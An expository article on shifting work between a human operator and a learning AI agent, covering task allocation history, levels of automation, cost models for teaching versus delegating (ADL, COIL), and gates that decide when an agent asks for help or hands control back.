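# Shifting work between a person and a learning AI agent in a shared task

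## What does it mean for work to shift from a person to a learning agent?

Engineers use the term *task allocation* for deciding which parts of a job a person does and which a machine does. They have argued over it since the early 1950s, first for air traffic control and cockpits and later for power plants, robots and cars. For most of that time they could treat the machine's skill as fixed. An autopilot, for example, didn't improve with use. A *learning agent* is an AI system whose skill changes with training or experience, so the sensible allocation changes too. As the agent improves at one part of the job, the *operator* (the person who shares the task with the agent and answers for the result) can hand over that part and turn to another, but sometimes has to take it back.

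### One operator and one cursor

*The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes a NASA computer program that imitates several jobs an aircraft crew does at the same time. In one window, the operator uses a joystick to keep a drifting cursor at the centre. In another, the pointers on four gauges waver around the middle of their scales, next to a green and a red light. When a pointer settles too high or too low, or a light changes, the operator presses the matching key. The operator also hears simulated air traffic control messages over headphones, and retunes a radio when a message is for call sign NGT504 but ignores those for other aircraft. The program also includes a fuel system with pumps and tanks, which this example leaves out. The cursor, the gauges and lights, and the messages are *subtasks*, parts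 of the shared task that either the operator or an agent could carry out.

The program can already control the cursor for the operator. When an experimenter switches the tracking window from "manual" to "auto", the operator no longer has to do anything in that window. The automatic mode works immediately and never improves. Suppose a learning agent replaced it.

At the start the operator does everything, but mostly watches the cursor, because it never stops drifting, and only glances at the gauges. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011) gives sample settings for the program's successor that allow ten seconds to catch a stray pointer, fifteen for a light and thirty for a message. Under these settings, an operator who first glances at a gauge eleven seconds after its pointer strays has already missed the fault.

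Then the operator teaches the agent, either by steering while the program records each cursor position and stick movement, or by letting the agent try and correcting it. This adds to the operator's work on the gauges and messages. Once the agent moves the cursor tolerably, the operator lets go of the stick and watches. Watching for failures in a subtask that the agent performs is *monitoring*. (The NASA manual uses "system monitoring" for the gauge subtask, where the watching is the operator's own job.) If the cursor wanders, the operator grabs the stick. Stopping, correcting or replacing the agent is an *intervention*.

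After a while the operator watches the cursor less closely and spends the time on the gauges and messages. The *handover*, the passing of the subtask to the agent, is therefore gradual, because the operator stops steering the cursor some time before they stop watching it. Then one day the drift turns faster than anything the agent practised on, the cursor leaves its box, and the operator has to take the stick back halfway through retuning a radio. This return is the *handback*, which driving researchers call a takeover. Lisanne Bainbridge's much-cited "Ironies of Automation" (1983) discusses this situation.

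### Sharing control and trading it

While the operator corrects a half-trained agent, both may be moving the cursor at once. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) calls this *sharing* control, Thomas Sheridan's term for a person and a computer working on one function at the same time. In *trading* control, only one acts at a time, and they take turns. Airline pilots trade control with the automation. They usually steer at takeoff, often leave both course and altitude to the automation in cruise, and may take one of the two back for the descent.

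Inagaki further divides sharing by the purpose of the help. Power steering extends what a driver can do. A lane-keeping system that adds some torque to the steering wheel relieves the driver of part of the effort. The driver and the car may also partition a function, as when the car holds its speed and the driver steers. For the cursor, the agent could correct sideways drift while the operator corrects vertical drift.

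That last arrangement could also be described as two subtasks with one owner each, so whether control counts as shared depends on how finely the task is divided. In *Dynamic Task Allocation for a Man-Machine Symbiotic System*, Parker and Pin (1987) set a practical limit on that division. They designed an allocator for a robot arm that takes commands from a person and from an intelligent controller, and they defined a subtask as the smallest unit that it makes sense to give to one of them. "Unplug cable" divides into finding the cable, moving to it, grasping it and pulling it, and they saw no point in dividing it further. Their arm accepts commands from only one source at a time, so the person and the controller can trade control but not share it. The cursor handover also ends in a trade, though the teaching before it may involve a good deal of sharing.

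### From Fitts's list to adaptive automation

The oldest way to allocate work is to compare what people and machines do well. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues made such a comparison with the machines of the day. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast, smooth and forceful responses to control signals, repetitive work, short-term storage, deduction, calculation and doing many things at once. Allocating work by this list would give control of the cursor to the machine.

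Inagaki collects objections to the list. Price and Sharit found it overgeneralised and lacking in numbers. Sheridan pointed out that designers need data for their particular context to use it, and mostly have none. He would keep the idea that people and machines complement each other but stop treating them as competitors. Inagaki adds that an operator who outperforms the machine when fresh may do worse than it after a long shift or under time pressure, so a decision about who does what is incomplete unless it also specifies when.

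William Rouse and his group at the University of Illinois had reached the same point in the 1970s while working on artificial intelligence for cockpits. They found that the pilot and the computer could each choose a reasonable course of action and still conflict. The list could not settle who should act, since either could have done the job acceptably. *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer* (Rouse, 1976) proposed letting the allocation vary with the situation. The group's test bed, described in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976), closely resembled the later NASA battery. A pilot steered a simulated aircraft along a map with a joystick, watched dials for a needle that pointed downward, and worked through a checklist to repair the fault. The group planned to vary the difficulty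 of the flying and the rate of faults, then add a computer aid with a fixed rule for when to help, and check whether pilots would notice if the aid got worse.

*Adaptive automation* changes who does what during operation, according to the state of the task or the operator. Allocation can also change without being adaptive. Inagaki imagines pilots who have set up an automatic landing when a controller sends them to a different runway that lacks the necessary equipment. They must fly the approach by hand, over mountains and in a hurry. The allocation has changed, but no rule changed it to improve performance or workload, and if anything the change made both worse. In the NASA battery, a script that returns the cursor to the operator at minute five, regardless of what is happening, makes the allocation dynamic but not adaptive. A rule that gives the cursor to the automation once the operator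 has missed two gauge faults would make it adaptive. The US Army's version of the battery, described in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024), includes adaptive changes driven by measured performance.

The *gate* is the rule, person or program that decides at each moment whether the agent may act. The operator's control over the gate is usually measured on a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). In the simplified form that Inagaki reprints, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first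 and may report afterwards. It always reports at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and decides for itself whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

A person can't approve each correction to a cursor that moves continuously, so the scale is more useful when applied to the handover itself. At level 5, the agent offers to take the cursor and waits for a key press; at level 6, it takes the cursor after a countdown; at level 7, it takes the cursor and sounds a tone. Inagaki puts the boundary between levels 5 and 6 because the operator no longer has final authority from level 6 up.

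There are arguments for letting either the operator or the computer control the gate. A computer can fail, so if it runs the gate, the operator may have to monitor the gate along with everything else. But Rouse argued that people most need help when they have the least capacity to ask for it. The experiments Inagaki reviews, several of which automated the tracking subtask, also support both sides. In one, people managed their fuel more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate the tracking. In others, the computer's timing could be better when workload jumped unexpectedly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. So who should control the gate seems to depend on how predictable the workload is and how tired the operator is. These arguments and experiments offer little guidance on a gate for an agent that is still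 learning.

### What learning adds

In Rouse's system, the division of work changes with the operator's load, not with the computer's skill. A learning agent could instead improve for months while the division of work stays the same. Either change can happen without the other, and the cursor example has both.

Fitts compared people with "present-day" machines, but a comparison with a learning agent soon goes out of date because the agent's abilities change. His list assigns fast, smooth control to machines, yet an agent that has just started learning steers worse than almost any operator. Whether the person or the agent should control the cursor therefore depends on how much the agent has learned so far.

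A learning agent's skill also depends on the conditions. Parker and Pin's allocator uses a table with a row for each capability of each party, giving ratings for quality and speed and the time when the party will be free. In their illustration, the person's sight is rated 10 out of 10, while the computer's ability to recognise a wrench is rated 4, which they gloss as "sometimes known". The allocator uses the table to find who is faster or better, depending on what the job requires. Parker and Pin meant the robot to learn from experience, from watching the person and from instruction, but they left the learning for later papers and took the starting ratings as given. Setting those ratings is the hard part for a learning agent. Its skill at "tracking" may be excellent in slow drift and poor in fast drift, with the boundary wherever its practice stopped. The table would then need a separate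 row for tracking in each condition, and most of those rows would be blank until somebody tested the agent in that condition.

In practice, operators often guess how far to rely on an agent. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments by Dzindolet and her colleagues on how well people judge this. Newcomers to an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy and relied on it even where their own judgement was better. After some experience with the aid, they neglected it even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own removed the neglect. Those results concern an aid whose performance stays the same. An operator who correctly learns to distrust a beginner agent may be wrong to distrust it a month later, because the agent has improved.

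### Load and attention on the operator's side

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. An operator who hands the cursor to an agent takes on the new task of checking on it. Whether this shift is worthwhile depends on a few quantities that researchers distinguish.

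*Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks demand. The NASA battery measures it with a questionnaire. The display freezes, and the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration on scales from 0 to 100. After the session, the operator picks the more important scale in each of the fifteen possible pairs, and these choices set the weights for averaging the ratings. The average measures how much workload the operator felt. It cannot show where any spare capacity went; finding that out requires counting missed faults and messages.

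*Attention* is the selection of some information for processing at the expense of the rest. Inagaki draws on Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which two tasks interfere a lot when they need the same mental resource and little when they need different ones, such as verbal and spatial processing. The operator has to watch both the cursor and the gauges, but hears the messages as spoken words. If the theory is right, handing over the cursor should help the operator with the gauges more than with the messages.

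An operator who stops attending to the cursor loses *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what will probably come next. An operator who has been busy with the radio may not know that the cursor sits left of centre, that the agent has been losing ground for half a minute, or that the cursor will soon be out of its box. *Complacency* is checking an automated subtask less than its failure rate and stakes warrant, so losing situation awareness does not by itself make an operator complacent. An agent that hardly ever fails at an unimportant subtask needs little checking. The amount of checking needed also changes as an agent learns, so a rate that was dangerously low in the first week may be higher than necessary by the sixth.

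### The cursor as a decision problem

The agent learns a *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A crude policy for the cursor is to push the stick against the displacement, pushing harder when the displacement is larger. Researchers usually state the problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. The *state* is the situation at one moment, the *action* is what the agent does, the *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, and the *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For this to hold, the state must include the cursor's velocity as well as its position, because a cursor moving quickly through the centre needs a different push from one at rest there.

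Training changes the policy so as to make the total reward over time as large as possible. A natural reward for the cursor is minus the square of its distance $d_t$ from the centre, which gives a total of

$$G = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_t^2 .$$

This fits the battery's own score. Santiago-Espada and colleagues' software reports the root-mean-square distance from the centre in pixels, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum d_t^2}$, so over a fixed number of readings a higher total means a lower error. Because the distances are squared, large ones lower the total disproportionately. Four readings of 20 pixels give a total of −1,600, while readings of 10, 10, 10 and 50 have the same average distance but give −2,800. The agent therefore learns to avoid one large excursion even if that means making several small ones. The software records this score only while the operator has the stick, so an experimenter who wants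 to compare operator and agent has to add the measurement for the agent.

The gate can also have a policy. In an early mathematical treatment, Rouse and colleagues modelled faults as customers in a queue, with the pilot and the computer as two servers, and looked for a rule that minimises the expected total cost (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). There is a cost for each customer waiting, for running a server, and for turning it on or off. For one standard single-server queue, they cite a solution with two thresholds, $M$ and $m$: turn the server on when more than $M$ customers are waiting and off when $m$ or fewer remain. With $M = 3$ and $m = 1$, the computer starts helping at the fourth fault and stops when one is left. Between the thresholds it stays on or off as it was, so small changes in the number of faults don't keep switching it. *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking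 Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations* (Chu and Rouse, 1979) uses a threshold policy of this kind for a computer that steps in when the person's workload becomes excessive and steps out when it is acceptable again.

The gap between the thresholds exists because of the *switching cost*, which is the time, effort and errors that a handover causes. For example, an operator taking over the cursor needs a second or two to find the stick and work out which way the cursor is moving. $G$ does not include the switching cost or the gauge faults that the operator misses while watching the agent.

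## When is a subtask worth handing over?

Teaching the cursor agent costs the operator time before it saves any. If the shift ends in ten minutes, it's quicker to keep steering.

*Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, 2022) treats this as a planning problem called Act, Delegate or Learn (ADL). In the paper's example, a factory receives its orders in the morning and has to fill them by evening, but its robots can't make some of the parts. The staff could teach the robots to make a part, but that effort is wasted if nobody orders the part again.

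### Act, Delegate or Learn

The agent is a robot, and the shared task is a list of $n$ subtasks in a fixed order. For each subtask, the planner picks one of three actions. The robot can *act*, attempting the subtask with a skill it already has. It can *delegate*, leaving the subtask to the operator (the reverse of a handover). Or it can *learn* from the operator's demonstration, which completes the subtask and gives the robot a new skill.

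The state is a pair $\langle \mathcal{L}, k \rangle$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the robot's library of skills and $k$ is the number of subtasks completed. Only *learn* changes the library. All three actions move the work on to the next subtask, because the operator finishes anything that the robot fails at. The cost of an action $a$ on subtask $i$ is

$$C(s_i,a)=\begin{cases} c_{\text{rob}}+\Pr(\text{fail})\,c_{\text{fail}} & \text{act}\\ c_{\text{hum}} & \text{delegate}\\ c_{\text{demo}} & \text{learn}\end{cases}$$

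The probability of failure is one minus the success probability of the best skill in the library. Someone who knows the domain sets the four costs, which can differ between subtasks. The repair cost $c_{\text{fail}}$ may be only the operator's time to finish the job, or much higher if the robot can break something.

The best plan has the lowest total expected cost. Checking every plan is hopeless for long lists, since there are $3^n$ of them: 59,049 for ten subtasks and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Vats and colleagues therefore write the problem as a *mixed integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For subtask $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the operator gives a demonstration, $y_i$ is 1 if the operator simply does the work, and $z_i = 1 - x_i - y_i$ is 1 if the robot tries. A fourth variable, $w_i$, is the probability that the operator has to repair a failure.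 The program minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{\text{demo}}(i)\,x_i + c_{\text{hum}}(i)\,y_i + c_{\text{rob}}(i)\,z_i + c_{\text{fail}}(i)\,w_i$$

with

$$w_i = 1-\max\{\rho_0,\ \rho_1(\tau_i)x_1,\ \dots,\ \rho_i(\tau_i)x_i,\ y_i\}.$$

$\rho_0$ is the chance that the skills the robot started with are good enough for subtask $\tau_i$, and $\rho_j(\tau_i)$ is the chance that a skill taught on subtask $j$ is good enough for it. Multiplying by $x_j$ removes the skills that nobody taught. The list inside the brackets stops at $i$ because a lesson can't help with work that is already finished. Setting $y_i$ to 1 makes the repair probability zero, so in this model the operator never fails. Taken literally, the formula also counts a possible failure on the subtask the operator demonstrates, but the cost function does not. The calculations below follow the cost function. In the paper's experiments, a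 commercial solver found the optimal plan in well under a second.

### Predicting what a lesson will cover

The program needs every $\rho_j(\tau_i)$ before any teaching has happened, when there are no learned skills to test. Vats and colleagues therefore train a small neural network classifier to predict, for a pair of subtasks, whether a robot taught on the first would succeed at the second.

The training data comes from simulation. The program picks a subtask at random, learns a skill for it, tries that skill on a set of other subtasks and records each success or failure. Then it repeats this with another subtask. A crude simulator can be good enough, because only the pattern of which subtasks resemble each other is transferred to the real robot. Transferring the skills themselves would normally require an accurate simulator.

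For Lego, they left physics out of the simulator. The robot had to press parts onto a base plate by tapping them, and they had found that one tap works up to about 3 cm away. The simulator takes a flat image of a part and calculates how many taps would cover it, and where. They photographed 15 parts ten times each, learned a skill for each of the 150 images, and tried every skill on every image.

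### Blocks and Lego

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to fit 20 blocks, each 1 cm wide, into slots 1.2 cm wide. Its estimate of each slot's position had a standard deviation of 3 mm, so it had to feel its way by touching its surroundings. The penalties were 10 for an attempt, 100 for the operator's own work, 100 for a repair and 200 for a lesson.

Vats and colleagues compared ADL with three simpler rules. Act-Delegate never asks for lessons and either tries the subtask or leaves it to the operator, whichever has the lower cost. Confidence-Based Autonomy never delegates. It tries if its predicted success is above a threshold and otherwise asks for a demonstration. Act-Learn Myopic compares the cost of an attempt with the cost of a lesson for the current subtask only. ADL had the lowest total cost however many skills the robot started with, but its lead shrank as that number grew.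 A robot that started with eight skills could do most of the blocks alone, and both ADL and Act-Delegate left nearly all the work to it.

The second experiment used a real robot arm and ten sets of ten Lego parts, with the same costs. The robot began with no tapping skills, so under Act-Delegate it gave every part to the operator. Under the myopic rule, it never asked for a lesson, because an attempt bound to fail cost 110 and a lesson cost 200. It kept failing, and each failure cost 10 more than leaving the part to the operator. Under Confidence-Based Autonomy, the robot asked for too many lessons, because the method didn't account for whether similar parts were still to come. ADL again had the lowest cost.

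These savings are calculated from four costs that the researchers chose, not from measurements of anyone's time. Each of the robot's "lessons" was drawn at random from five recordings made beforehand for that part. The results also date from 2022. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) notes that large-scale training has since produced general-purpose robot policies, though these are often unreliable in situations that the training didn't cover. A robot that starts from such a policy can already do more of the list, and the block experiment suggests that planning its lessons would then save less.

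### The break-even point

With the costs used in both experiments, a robot attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ costs $10 + 100(1-p)$ on average. This is less than the operator's 100 whenever $p$ is above 0.1. A robot that fails on eight parts in ten is still worth using if it already has the skill and repairing a failure costs no more than the model assumes.

Teaching the agent is worthwhile only if the lesson applies to enough similar subtasks. Suppose there are $n$ of them, the operator demonstrates the first, and the agent then succeeds on each later one with probability 0.9. The first costs 200, and each later one has an expected cost of $10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 20$. The expected total is $200 + 20(n-1)$, compared with $100n$ if the operator does all of them. Teaching therefore costs slightly more for two subtasks and less for three or more.

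In ADL, somebody always notices a failure without effort, so the model has no monitoring cost. The operator of the cursor, however, has to watch it. We can extend the model, in a way the 2022 paper does not, by adding a monitoring cost of 50 to each attempt. This figure is illustrative and assumes that watching the robot takes the operator half as much effort as doing the work.

| Similar subtasks | Operator does all | Teach, no monitoring cost | Teach, monitoring costs 50 |
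|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | 270 |
| 3 | 300 | 240 | 340 |
| 4 | 400 | 260 | 410 |
| 5 | 500 | 280 | 480 |

Teaching now pays only from the fifth subtask. The success probability that justifies an attempt with an existing skill rises from 0.1 to 0.6. In general, if $a$ is the full cost of one attempt, including monitoring and the expected repair, teaching pays when

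$$n > \frac{c_{\text{demo}} - a}{c_{\text{hum}} - a}, \qquad a < c_{\text{hum}}.$$

If monitoring costs 80, $a$ reaches 100 and no number of repetitions recovers the cost of the lesson. An operator who watches only the first two attempts would break even at the fourth subtask but might miss later failures.

Two recent papers on AI agents do count this cost. *READY or Not* (2026) divides the operating cost of a deployed agent into the agent's part and the part for human review and intervention. Both parts depend on the oversight rule, so the same agent can be worth using under one rule and too expensive under another. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes a separate cost for checking and models the chance of catching an error as dependent on the effort spent. It also models the worker's and the institution's losses from a failure separately. If the operator bears the cost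 of monitoring and the employer bears the losses from failures, they can disagree about a handover even when they agree on every probability.

### Lessons that fail

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends ADL in a planner called COIL. Its robot can also ask how the operator wants something done, such as which bin an object belongs in. COIL treats planning as a *facility location problem*, in which a company decides where to open warehouses so that building them and serving all its customers costs as little as possible. A lesson is like a warehouse because it takes effort once and then serves all the later subtasks that resemble it. A subtask done by the operator is like a warehouse with a single customer. Good approximate methods exist for this problem, so COIL can replan after every action.

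In a simulated grid world, a robot had to deliver 15 objects of nine kinds. Each object left to the operator cost 80, each attempt by the robot 10, and each question about preferences 20. Teaching one skill cost 50, 100 or 200. At a teaching cost of 100, a lesson and a question together reduce the total cost once the robot has delivered two objects of that kind. At 200, it takes four, and few kinds came up four times in a list of 15. This largely explains why COIL taught about four skills on average at a teaching cost of 100 but only 0.37 at 200, where it left 13 of the 15 objects to the operator.

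An operator working alone would have spent 1,200. At the middle teaching price, COIL's plans cost 840 on average, a saving of 30%. At the high price they cost 1,158, a saving of 3.5%, which hardly justifies using a robot. A version of ADL that asked about preferences whenever it was unsure cost 893 at the middle price and 1,200 at the high price. At the low price, all the methods cost the same.

ADL also plans as if every lesson will work. COIL estimates the chance that teaching will succeed and lowers the estimate after a failure. In a simulated packing job with 30 objects, some were mugs too wide for the gripper, so nobody could teach the robot to pick them up. With a high penalty for teaching, COIL's total was 2,099. Without the updates, the same planner's estimate stayed high and its total reached 2,495, more than the 2,400 for the operator working without a robot.

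The margin was also small on a real conveyor belt, where handling 20 objects by hand had a total cost of 1,000 for the operator. Over four runs, COIL averaged 870 and the ADL version averaged 1,075. In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn to handle a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface confused the camera, and COIL's total rose to 1,280. As in 2022, the researchers assigned the costs. A pretrained program gave the demonstrations, so these runs don't show how tiring it is to teach a robot while objects keep arriving.

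### When nobody knows what is coming

Both planners need to know the list in advance. A factory that has the day's orders roughly knows its list, but the cursor's operator doesn't know how much fast drift there will be in the next hour.

Uncertainty about whether a subtask will return can change the best time to teach it. Suppose a new kind of subtask has just come up, and it is equally likely never to return or to return four more times. With the ADL costs and no monitoring, leaving everything to the operator costs 300 on average. Teaching at once costs 200 if the subtask never returns and 280 if it does, an average of 240. Doing the first one by hand and teaching only if a second arrives costs 100 or 360, an average of 230, so waiting is slightly better. If all five subtasks were certain to come, teaching at once would be better, because it would cost 280 rather than 360.

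Operators could also pay to learn about future demand, for instance by asking customers about next week's orders. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) adds this option to the warehouse problem. In its numerical results, learning about demand saved the most when demand was initially very uncertain and information was cheap, and it sometimes changed where the warehouses should go. A lesson in COIL corresponds to a warehouse, so the same should hold for choosing which skills to teach, but the paper doesn't test this.

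The value of a skill can also depend on other skills. Subtasks in ADL are independent, but *Deliberate Practice* covers subtasks that follow each other, such as opening a microwave and closing it again. In one example, a robot can earn a reward of 1 with one skill or a reward of 4 with two others used in sequence. All three skills start with a success probability of 0.1 and gain 0.1 per round of practice, and the robot has time for 20 rounds. A robot that always practises the skill that helps most right now works on the single skill and ends with a reward of 1. Practising the other two helps less at first, because each is nearly useless until the other improves, but 18 rounds make both reliable enough to earn the reward of 4.

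The robot in that study practises without a human teacher during its downtime. If an agent can learn this way, the operator avoids most of the 200 for a lesson, and a handover can become worthwhile much sooner. The operator still has to monitor the result.

### The value of the operator's freed time

ADL minimises effort. It gives no value to what the operator does with the freed time, such as catching more gauge faults.

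Teaching is still worthwhile from the third subtask if we double the cost of the operator's time to account for gauges that need constant attention. Doing the work, repairing failures and teaching then cost 200, 200 and 400, while running the robot still costs 10. The success probability remains 0.9, and monitoring still has no cost. Doubling the cost of the operator's time makes the time saved more valuable, but it also makes the lesson more expensive.

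The timing matters more. If the operator teaches the agent in a quiet hour, at the original values, and all the later subtasks arrive in a busy hour, teaching is worthwhile from the second subtask. If the operator teaches in the busy hour and the later subtasks arrive in a quiet one, it is worthwhile only from the fourth. In the cursor example, the timing is bad at first because the operator has to teach the agent while still doing everything else. These calculations also extend ADL, and the doubling is arbitrary.

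*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a formal treatment of a busy operator. In the paper's setup, a language model answers questions, and a gate either releases each answer or sends the question to human experts, who are always right but work through a queue. Each waiting question adds a penalty every round. The best rule is to send a question to the experts when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the marginal penalty for asking, which includes the delay to later questions.

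In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's answer and 0.03 for each round of waiting. A new question arrives every round, but the experts finish one in only 35% of rounds. Under their formula, the gate should never ask the experts when the language model's accuracy is above about 0.69, and this threshold falls as the queue grows. The queue is full once eight questions are waiting, and the gate then has to use the language model's answer, however poor it is. Gates that considered the queue generally did much better than gates that ignored it, except when the experts could answer immediately. ADL assumes the equivalent of an immediate answer, since its operator is always available to teach or repair at a fixed penalty.

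The waiting cost is only a stand-in for the value of freed time, because it measures the harm to questions in the queue but not the harm elsewhere, such as when an operator neglects the gauges to repair the cursor's position. The model also assumes that experts never get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops that assumption. Its gate uses an expert's recent record to decide whether to hand them a case, because fatigue and bias change how reliable people are. This improved results in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. In ADL's terms, $y_i = 1$ would no longer guarantee a repair probability of zero, and the case for a handover would strengthen towards the end of a long shift.

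### Planning lessons for language-model agents

Researchers often treat teaching and allocation as separate steps. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) places role assignment after the robot has its skills and the team has its plan, which is too late to decide whether a skill is worth teaching.

*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps for language-model agents. Several agents work on a problem together, and each can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one or defer to an expert. The reward is the correctness of the answer minus a small penalty, which is largest for deferring. The expert's answer then becomes training data, so deferring serves as both *delegate* and *learn*.

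The agents deferred less often at each stage of training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained agents deferred in 29% of their decisions. Training on the reward alone reduced this to 26%, and adding the expert's answers as lessons reduced it to 17%. On a broad test of knowledge, the share fell from 19% to 15% and then to 5%. Accuracy rose over the full training on both, so the agents were not simply forgoing help they needed. Most of the drop came with the lessons, which fits ADL's account of teaching as effort spent early to reduce later requests to the operator.

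The reward contains no term for what a lesson will save later. It weighs only the present answer against the present penalty, much like the myopic rule that never led to a request for a Lego lesson. By contrast, Saketos and colleagues' gate plans ahead for the queue, but their language model never improves, and expert answers teach the gate only when to trust that model. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, the "human expert" was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the penalty for asking did not represent a real person's time.

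## How can one tell that the agent is ready to take over?

ADL and COIL assign subtasks based on the agent's chance of success, which somebody has to find out. How sure they need to be that the agent will succeed depends on whether the operator will keep watching. In the earlier example with a monitoring cost of 50, a success rate above 60% was enough because the operator was there to repair the failures. An agent that nobody watches usually needs a much higher success rate.

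### Who runs the gate

The operator can decide when to switch control by watching the agent, taking over when something looks wrong and handing control back when it looks safe. This takes the most attention. An operator who supervises the cursor agent this way has a hand free but must keep watching the tracking window. They also have to guess what the agent will do next, both when they take the stick and when they give it back.

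The agent can use its own confidence to decide when to ask for help. Its policy produces a confidence score with each action, and the agent stops and asks when the score is too low. The operator can work on the gauges until a request comes, but then has to leave them. Between requests, the operator relies on the agent's silence as a sign that all is well.

A separate program can also run the gate by predicting from the situation whether the agent is about to make a mistake. The operator again waits to be interrupted. The program may catch errors that the agent makes confidently, but designers often train it on the same demonstrations as the agent, so it can have the same blind spots. Someone also has to test it. Robotics papers call both of these automatic arrangements "robot-gated".

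### Asking when unsure

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014; first published in 2009) describes an agent that decides for itself whether it is ready to take over. The agent learns from demonstrations, each pairing a situation with the action the operator chose. A classifier then selects an action for each new situation and outputs a confidence level for that choice.

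Before acting, the agent checks whether the situation is familiar and compares its confidence with a threshold. A situation counts as unfamiliar if its distance from the most similar one the operator has demonstrated is more than three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbor. The program sets a separate confidence threshold for each boundary between actions by testing the classifier on demonstrations it has held back and averaging the confidence of the wrong answers.

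If either check fails, the agent pauses, the operator demonstrates the right action, and the program adds the demonstration to the training data. The distance check is necessary because a classifier can be very confident where it has no data. For example, if the demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

The operator can also correct an action that passed both checks, by indicating what the agent should have done instead. Chernova and Veloso tested the gate with and without these corrections in a driving simulator. The agent's car moved at 60 mph through traffic moving at 20 to 40 mph, and could only stay in its lane or move left or right.

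| How demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars after training |
|---|---|---|
| Operator guesses what will help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asks, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asks, calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Operator corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Agent asks and operator corrects | 703 | 0% |

With calculated thresholds alone, the agent stopped requesting demonstrations after 504 but still hit other cars. An operator who took the end of the requests as a sign of readiness would have handed over too early. When the operator could also correct the agent, the agent requested 83% of all demonstrations, but corrections made up 73% of the last hundred. The operator's supervision therefore mattered most when the agent had almost stopped making requests.

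Using corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the combined version but led to more collisions during training, 278 compared with 188. The only teacher was one of the authors, and the simulator paused during requests, so the experiment doesn't show how well other people would cope in moving traffic. The version that Vats and colleagues compared with ADL used a fixed threshold. In the driving test, a fixed threshold took twice as many demonstrations as calculated thresholds.

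### Two thresholds instead of one

A gate with a single threshold can switch control back and forth rapidly when the agent is close to the threshold. SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, has this problem. It calls the operator when a separate classifier predicts that the agent's action would differ from the operator's by more than a set amount, and returns control to the agent as soon as the predicted difference is within that amount.

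*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the classifier for calling the operator but changes the rule for returning control. While the operator acts, the program compares their action with the one the agent would have taken, instead of predicting the difference. The agent resumes only when this difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the two thresholds serves the same purpose as the gap between $M$ and $m$ in Rouse's queue.

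Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the operator as

$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $L$ is the time each one takes, and $D$ is the number of actions the operator performs. Ten interventions of two actions each cost $20L + 20$, while two interventions of ten actions each cost $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

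In three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger, though a program played the operator. A person then supervised a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. The robot succeeded in eight of ten trials with LazyDAgger and two of ten with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger required 21 switches rather than 53, but 43 operator actions rather than 34. If the operator's burden is the total time spent on switches and actions, LazyDAgger is less of a burden when a switch takes longer than about 0.3 of an action.

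In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the gate didn't call the operator even though the agent's action was far from what the operator would have done. A better rule for returning control can't fix that. The method also assumes that the task can pause until the operator arrives, which is true when handling cloth but not when controlling the cursor, because the cursor keeps drifting.

### Novelty, risk and a budget

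A large difference between the agent's action and the operator's isn't always dangerous. A robot arm can take many paths through empty space, but a small error while it grasps something can ruin the attempt. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore bases the gate on two other estimates.

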